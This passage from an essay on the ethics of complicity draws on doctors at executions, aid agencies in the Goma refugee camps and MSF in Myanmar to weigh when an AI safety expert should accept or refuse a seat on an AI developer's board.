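The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions, although it lets them give a condemned prisoner a sedative beforehand if he asks for one. Some doctors take part anyway, and Gawande interviewed several of them. Their best argument is that the state will kill the prisoner whatever they do, often using staff who struggle to find a vein, and that a skilled person can spare him a lot of pain.

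The argument against attending is that a doctor's presence gives an execution cover. It makes the killing look like a medical procedure, which makes it easier for courts and voters to accept the next one. A doctor could draw on Williams to explain that she can't attend because healing people is what her life is about. But if the man on the table is in agony for half an hour because she stayed at home, she will find it hard to escape the charge of self-indulgence. Someone who thinks in terms of dirty hands could attend, treat attending as a wrong she had to commit, and spend the rest of her time trying to abolish the death penalty.

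Lepora and Goodin defend a doctor in a comparable position. They think she should treat a tortured prisoner who asks for treatment, even if this makes her complicit in the torture. Henry Shue objected that some torture aims to reduce people to an infantile state, in which they can't make decisions about their own treatment. Lepora and Goodin answered that turning the prisoner away on those grounds would leave him with no help at all and might even reinforce the torturers' message that he is no longer an adult. Despite his objection, Shue agreed in *Complicity and torture* (2017) that contributing to another's wrong can sometimes be right.

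If a prisoner asks for a doctor to be at his execution, it is difficult to say that she wrongs him by coming. One remaining objection concerns the prisoners who come after him. Gawande's own objection was that the government shouldn't subvert medicine's basic ethical principles. He concluded that the law should bar doctors and nurses from executions, and that the country should abolish the death penalty if executions without them proved unconstitutionally cruel. Unlike the prisoner, the people whom an AI developer puts at risk haven't asked a safety expert to join its board on their behalf, so she has to rely on her own judgement of what would be good for them, as the developer does.

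### The camps at Goma

In July 1994, after the genocide in Rwanda, hundreds of thousands of Hutu refugees crossed into Zaire and settled around the town of Goma. Cholera broke out and killed tens of thousands. The soldiers and militias who had carried out the genocide were also in the camps and soon ran them. They stole aid, recruited and trained fighters, killed opponents, and used the refugees as a shield. Aid agencies couldn't feed the refugees without dealing with these men, and doing so gave the men supplies and a kind of recognition.

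The agencies disagreed about whether to stay. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, withdrew in November 1994. Its Belgian and Dutch sections stayed into the following year, hoping to improve conditions and reduce the abuses. Neither leaving nor staying broke the militias' hold on the camps. Other agencies kept working after the French section left, and the camps lasted until fighting dispersed them in late 1996.

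Lepora and Goodin judge that the agencies were complicit because they helped keep the militias in control and knew, or should have known, that they were doing so. But when every option, including leaving, is wrong in some way, Lepora and Goodin think the best guide is the consequences. At the height of the cholera epidemic, the good that medical help did justified the harm it contributed to. They say an agency should refuse when that harm would overwhelm the good, and that judging this requires a careful look at the case. Reagle reports that they also reject pure intentions as an excuse.

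So both halves of MSF may have been right, at different times. The case for staying was strongest in July, when people were dying by the thousand and intravenous fluids could save them, and weaker by the winter, when the militias had settled in. A safety expert working with a developer rarely has a reason to stay as clear as a cholera epidemic, and her reasons can weaken so slowly that no particular month seems like the time to leave.

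Lepora and Goodin single out one contribution as definitely essential to the abuse, and it came at the beginning, when the camps were set up without separating fighters from civilians. Nobody could undo this afterwards, and later remedies sometimes made things worse. When security deteriorated, the UN refugee agency hired 300 people with powers of arrest, but let the camp leaders choose them. It also let militia leaders draw up the lists for distributing food. A safety committee would have much the same flaw if the chief executive picked its members and it saw only what he sent it. An expert is in the best position to object to such terms before she joins.

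Most of the agencies didn't even express disapproval of the abuses. They might have lost their access if they had spoken out, but their silence let donors and the public think of the camps as ordinary refuges.

### Whether complicity is any guide

Lepora herself faced a blunter version of the problem. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, recounts how a young soldier asked her, after a medical talk in a war-torn country, whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes. Letting a woman catch a disease in order to stay uninvolved would have been monstrous, but Lepora had also advised a man on how to rape. The reviewer expects some readers to find the book too liberal or too consequentialist, but thinks its main purpose is to make people notice early that they have "a case to answer".

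The book's most famous example is Oskar Schindler, who supported the German war effort with his factories and saved more than a thousand Jews. His case is easier than the safety expert's. He knew whom he was saving and how many, and hardly anyone thought better of the Nazis because of him.

*Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (Calain, 2017) accepts Lepora and Goodin's strict definition of complicity, which doesn't require the accomplice to share the wrongdoer's purpose. Calain calls that omission perhaps controversial, but convincing. He also says that aid workers often face ethical challenges, some of which bring a "distressful sense of complicity". That distress deserves attention, but it doesn't reliably show whether a compromise is wrong, because conscientious people can feel terrible about a justified compromise and others can feel nothing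 about an indefensible one.

According to Walker and London (2018), Pete Buth and colleagues argue that worries about complicity often stifle ethical debate and encourage "moral narcissism", a concern with one's image as a good person at the expense of those who need help. In one of their cases, the government of Myanmar told MSF in 2014 to leave Rakhine state, where it had been treating wounded Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. Speaking out about the violence might have ended MSF's programme elsewhere in the country, which treated up to 35,000 people with HIV. MSF stayed in the country, and some accused it of complicity through silence. Buth and colleagues accept that the silence may have contributed to the violence, but object that calling it complicity doesn't tell MSF what to do about its HIV patients.

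They are right that the word can't settle the decision. But it does bring in a consideration that the person deciding might prefer to ignore. In the worked example, an expert who ignored the cover would value her seat at 5. Walker and London reply that neglecting complicity can foster a different form of moral narcissism, and that an agency in this position creates risks for others by contributing to wrongful acts. People can be vain about how much good they are doing at least as easily as about their own innocence, and safety experts whom powerful people consult are probably more exposed to the first kind of vanity.

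Buth and colleagues also suggest that aid organisations consult detainees before deciding whether to stay in a detention centre. An AI safety expert can't consult everyone whom a developer puts at risk, but she could describe the terms of her seat to people with no stake in the company and ask whether they would want her to take it.

### When to accept a seat and when to refuse

Somebody who judges the exchange by its results should accept the seat if she can name a decision the developer is likely to face, explain how she would hear of it in time, and say what would make the others give way. Since people in her position tend to overrate their influence, she should first halve her estimate of it. In the example, a 4 percent chance only breaks even, so she would need to believe she had an 8 percent chance. She should refuse if private advice would do nearly as well, or if someone equally forceful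 would take the seat anyway and she has other useful work. She should also decide beforehand what would make her resign, tell at least one person who will hold her to it, and arrange her finances so that she can afford to leave.

Somebody who thinks we bear extra responsibility for harm we contribute to needs better odds. If she gives that harm a weight of one and a half, she needs a 6 percent chance, or 12 percent before halving. If she believes that no amount of good could justify lending her name to a reckless company, no chance is high enough, but she can still advise the company if it keeps her role private. She could also take a public role during a short, definite emergency, as a doctor might have gone to Goma in July 1994 and left when the epidemic ended. She should refuse any post that would require her to vote for, or defend, what she considers wrong.

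Both should turn down a seat if the contract would stop them from explaining why they left. Without that freedom, an expert can't make a credible threat, correct the impression her name has given, or warn the next person the developer invites. A developer that wants her advice more than her reputation has little to lose by guaranteeing that freedom in writing before it announces her appointment.
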